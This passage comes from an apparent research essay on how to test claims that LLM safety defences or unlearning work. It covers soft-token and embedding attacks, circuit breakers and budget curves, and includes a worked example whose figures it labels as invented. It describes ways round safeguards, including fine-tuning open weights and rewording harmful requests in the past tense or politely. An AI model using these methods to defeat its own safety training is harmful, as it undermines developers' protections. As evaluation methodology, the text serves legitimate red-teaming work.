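| The model lacks the knowledge | An attack that never uses the answers, on this model and on one that never learned them | Clearly more correct answers than the untrained model gives | A lower bound on what remains, or nothing at all if the attack aims at the answers |
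| Text users can't get the behaviour | Text attacks by programs and people on the deployed system | One typed prompt that works | A success is a warning but beside the point as proof |

### What would refute each claim

The claim about holders of the weights covers every possible attack, so a single success by any method refutes it. No number of failed attacks can prove it. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, explain this with bounds. Let C(x) be the set of inputs that the attacker may use in place of x, and let d measure how much two outputs differ. The worst that the attacker can do is

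δ*(x) = max over x̃ in C(x): d( f(x), f(x̃) )

An attack finds one such input, so δ* is at least the change in output that this input causes. A stronger attack can raise this lower bound but never reduce it. Only a certificate, a proof that covers every input in C(x), can put an upper bound on δ*. Schwinn and colleagues note that certified bounds were already far above the attack results for smaller models, and they expect the problem to be worse for language models.

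The claim also has to define what counts as the behaviour. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that asking a model to repeat a harmful text makes it produce harmful text without revealing a new weakness. A continuous attack that dictates a complete answer does much the same thing, using vectors instead of a written request.

A defence can increase the effort an attack takes without preventing it, so a 100 per cent success rate doesn't refute a claim about effort. But the claim has to cover the easiest attack available. If a defence makes soft tokens take forty times as much effort to find but leaves fine-tuning as easy as before, someone who holds the weights will fine-tune the model instead.

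Testing a claim that a model lacks knowledge requires separating ignorance from refusal, because either can lower a harmfulness score. Hossain and colleagues found that malicious tampering raised the average harmfulness score to 0.76 for Qwen3-0.6B-Base and 0.84 for the larger Qwen3-8B-Base. The two models refused about equally often after tampering. The smaller one scored lower mainly because its answers were vaguer and less convincing, so its score is weak evidence of how well it was protected.

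For a chatbot that takes only text, the relevant target is the whole service. Schwinn and colleagues point out that a real attacker has to get past filters on the input and output, and perhaps a monitor that detects repeated requests. A test on the model alone leaves out these defenses, so it may overstate the danger. If the testers try only automated attacks, the test may also miss a typed prompt that works.

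### Success plotted against a budget

When an attack reaches a 100 per cent success rate on every model, that final rate can't show whether a defence achieved anything. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, ran their improved attack on two models with circuit breakers and three without, and it succeeded on every request to all five. This refutes the claim that the defended models withstand the attack, but doesn't show whether the defence made the attack slower.

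A curve of success against budget can show that. Let b_i be the smallest budget with which the attack succeeds on request i. For n requests, the share that the attack breaks within a budget b is

S(b) = (number of requests with b_i ≤ b) / n

The tester plots S(b) for the model with and without the defence. The vertical distance between the curves at a given budget is the difference in success rate, and the horizontal distance at a given success rate is the extra budget the attacker needs. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing either success rates at equal budgets or budgets at equal success rates. They criticise most papers for reporting only one point, usually the highest success rate the researchers had the resources to reach. GCG looks inefficient in many comparisons because researchers run it with its large default number of steps, although it often succeeds with far fewer.

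The four usual budgets need different experiments:

- For steps, one long run per request is enough, provided the tester scores an answer at every step or at regular intervals.
- For soft tokens, the tester has to repeat the attack with one vector, two vectors and so on.
- For the norm, the tester should repeat the attack under several caps. The distance that an uncapped attack happened to travel is only an upper limit on the distance it needed.
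- For computation, the tester counts arithmetic operations. This is the best choice for comparing different kinds of attack, since a step of fine-tuning and a step of an embedding attack may require very different amounts of work.

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing open-weight models, already provides some of the software for this. It includes an embedding attack with adjustable norm limits and scores an answer at every step by default. It records the number of model queries, the number of arithmetic operations and the elapsed time. It also separates the compute used to find an attack from the compute used to sample answers, because some methods search for a long time and need one answer, while others search very little and need thousands.

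Hossain and colleagues present their 2026 benchmark as the first standard basis for comparing how well open-weight models resist tampering. It runs the embedding attack at only one setting for every model, with 20 soft tokens, 100 steps and a step size of 0.001. A defence that raised the number of steps needed from 10 to 400 would look excellent in this test, even though an attack that ran for 3,000 steps would still break it.

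An average can hide how much prompts vary in difficulty. When Chen and colleagues used a chat format to attack the model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter, they needed an average of 4.12 soft tokens per prompt. The average was 1.61 without the three prompts that needed 16 each. A curve would have shown that most prompts were easy and a few were much harder.

### Control conditions

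A curve for the defended model means little without a comparison, most importantly with the same model before the defence, using the same requests, prompt format and attack settings. Excluding the three difficult prompts, Chen and colleagues needed an average of 1.61 soft tokens in the chat format and 4.60 in another, with identical weights. A tester who used different formats for the undefended and defended models could mistake a nearly threefold difference caused by formatting for an effect of the defence. None of the three unprotected models that Schwinn and Geisler attacked was the original version of a defended one, so those results can't isolate the effect of circuit breaking.

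To test whether a model still has some knowledge, the tester needs a model that never had it. Rando and colleagues explain why such a model is hard to obtain. Retraining a large model without the information can cost millions of dollars, and leaving out the obvious source may not be enough, since a model can learn the plot of Harry Potter from reviews and encyclopedia articles. Invented facts avoid both problems. The tester fine-tunes one copy of a model on them and another copy on the same kind of facts about other invented people, so that the second copy learns the style of the answers but not the answers themselves.

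The tester can also use random strings as targets, as Chen and colleagues did, and make them as long as the answers. If the attack can produce those strings, it could have supplied the answers too.

Harmless targets show whether the attack works when the model's safety training doesn't interfere. Schwinn and colleagues propose training a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. The trigger's own embeddings are a solution, so the tester knows that one exists. If an attack can set those positions but doesn't find any solution, its search has failed. A program can score the output by comparing it with the key, without having to judge harm. For a continuous attack, the target should be an opening such as "The key is", without the key itself, because the attack could otherwise write the key into the vectors. If the key is a random eight-digit number, the chance of guessing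 it is one in 100 million.

A held-out set of requests guards against two kinds of leakage. A universal attack may overfit the requests used to optimise it, and a defence may overfit the requests and target phrases used to train it. Beyer and colleagues give R2D2 as an example of the second kind, because it resists attacks that aim at its training target phrases better than it resists PAIR, though the published PAIR results conflict. They recommend fixed, separate sets for training and testing, and new test sets at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter.

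### A worked design with invented figures

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer trains a chat model on private details about 200 fictional authors, such as their home towns and their parents' jobs. The developer then applies a defence meant to keep the model from revealing them. An auditor prepares three models from the same base:

- The undefended model learned the details and has only ordinary safety tuning.
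- The tested model learned the details and then received the defence.
- The untrained control learned about other fictional authors and received the same defence.

The auditor writes 100 questions and uses none of them to train the defence or choose the attack's settings. For each question, the attack optimises one soft token to make the model begin with an agreeing opening that doesn't contain the answer. When the model writes this opening itself and then gives an answer, right or wrong, the auditor records the number of attack steps and scores only that answer.

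The table shows the percentage of questions that each model has tried to answer by a given step.

| Steps allowed | Undefended model | Tested model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 2 |
| 50 | 96 | 9 |
| 400 | 100 | 50 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 100 |

Attacks eventually succeed 100 per cent of the time on both models, but the median attack takes 10 steps on the undefended model and 400 on the tested one, 40 times as many. The defence appears to stop nearly every attack if the test ends at 50 steps, and to do nothing if it ends at 3,000.

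The auditor then counts correct answers. The tested model gets 62 of the 100 questions right and the untrained control gets 8, presumably by guessing common towns and jobs. The gap is 54 percentage points, with a standard error of

√( 0.62 · 0.38 / 100 + 0.08 · 0.92 / 100 ) = 0.056

The 95 per cent interval is 54 ± 1.96 · 5.6, or about 43 to 65 points. This formula treats the two sets of answers as independent. Both models get the same questions, so a paired comparison would be more exact, but it wouldn't change the conclusion.

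The tested model clearly retains many of the details, because the attack never used an answer and guessing can't explain a gap this large. If the model guesses as well as the control on the details it lacks, it retains about (62 − 8) / (100 − 8) = 59 per cent of the details. The result therefore refutes both the claim that the model lacks the knowledge and the claim that no one with the weights can extract it.

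The 38 wrong answers alone don't show that the defence removed anything, so the auditor also has to score the undefended model. If that model gets 64 questions right, the defence has hidden the details and removed almost none. If it gets 95 right, some of the details may be gone, or this attack may be too weak to recover them.

The ratio of 40 supports the claim that the tested model takes more steps to attack, but only for this attack. Each median is an upper limit on the number of steps an attacker needs, because a better attack might need fewer, so the ratio could be too high or too low. If a better starting point cut the steps on the tested model from 400 to 100 and made no difference on the undefended one, the ratio would fall to 10.

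Some of the delay may also be unrelated to the private details. Suppose the auditor tries the same opening on harmless questions and finds that the tested model needs eight times as many steps as the undefended one. The defence has then made the phrase harder to elicit in general. If the two effects multiply, only a factor of five is specific to the protected questions.

A large ratio can still mean a short delay. At 0.05 seconds per step, the median attack takes half a second without the defence and 20 seconds with it. An attacker with 100 questions would need roughly half an hour instead of a minute, which would deter very few people.

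The experiment doesn't test the claim about text users. To test that claim, the auditor would have to attack the same model with typed prompts, and then test the service that uses it.

Two changes to the example show why the control matters. If the auditor had used the complete correct answers as targets, the tested model and the control would probably both have scored 100, leaving no gap. If the original attack had produced 10 correct answers from the tested model and 8 from the control, the interval for the gap would run from about −6 to 10 points. That result would be consistent with complete removal, but also with the model retaining a tenth of the details.

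### Whether the test is worth running

Schwinn and Geisler give two reasons to run unconstrained embedding attacks. People who download a model can use these attacks on it, and a surprisingly good score against these attacks can expose a faulty evaluation. They agree that the threat is unrealistic for closed models.

Schwinn and colleagues (2025) are more cautious. They say that attackers with no constraints can usually get past any defence, so such tests are better for checking an evaluation than for modelling a real threat. They also doubt that this check carries over to language models, because even unconstrained attacks often need a lot of manual work to succeed. That doubt applies more to text attacks than to embedding attacks, since Schwinn and Geisler's embedding attack broke all five models without any tuning of its settings. But in later experiments, attacks with optimised vectors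 failed on many requests to Llama 3.1, so the check still depends on a strong search.

Rando and colleagues object to a wider trend towards more powerful attackers. With image classifiers, researchers limited attackers to changes with a small norm. Any robust classifier had to withstand such changes, although withstanding them didn't prove that it was secure, and the shared limit let researchers compare defences. With language models, researchers let attackers use almost any input and often change the weights too. Rando and colleagues call the threat models used for unlearning "overly strong" and warn that another decade of such work may bring no meaningful progress.

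They ask researchers to say whether a study is about real-world security or scientific understanding. Carlini and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2019, between stopping an actual adversary and measuring progress in machine learning. For security, the continuous attack matters mainly when people can get the weights, and even then fine-tuning is usually the bigger threat. For science, it doesn't matter whether anyone would use the attack, but the problem has to be well defined. An embedding attack has usable gradients and an exact target, which most text attacks lack. But it has no natural limit, so a series of fixed budgets suits scientific work better than one unlimited run.

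Some evidence supports the worry that the test distracts from text attacks. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that image classifiers trained to withstand small pixel changes could still fail when the colours or the weather changed. They also cite studies in which most leading language models of the time answered harmful requests simply put in the past tense or worded politely. People found these weaknesses, which automated attacks had missed. A team that judged its chatbot only by its resistance to soft tokens could easily miss them too.

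The embedding attack takes seconds per request, so running it takes little time away from other tests. Schwinn and colleagues fear that few outsiders will re-test defences for language models, because text attacks take so many resources and often fail. But two researchers used an embedding attack to overturn a published result within about a month. Its speed makes it a good early test for any defence that is said to have changed what a model can do, and for any model whose weights the developer plans to release. The developer of a closed, text-only chatbot has less reason to run it and should rely mainly on text attacks, including handwritten ones.
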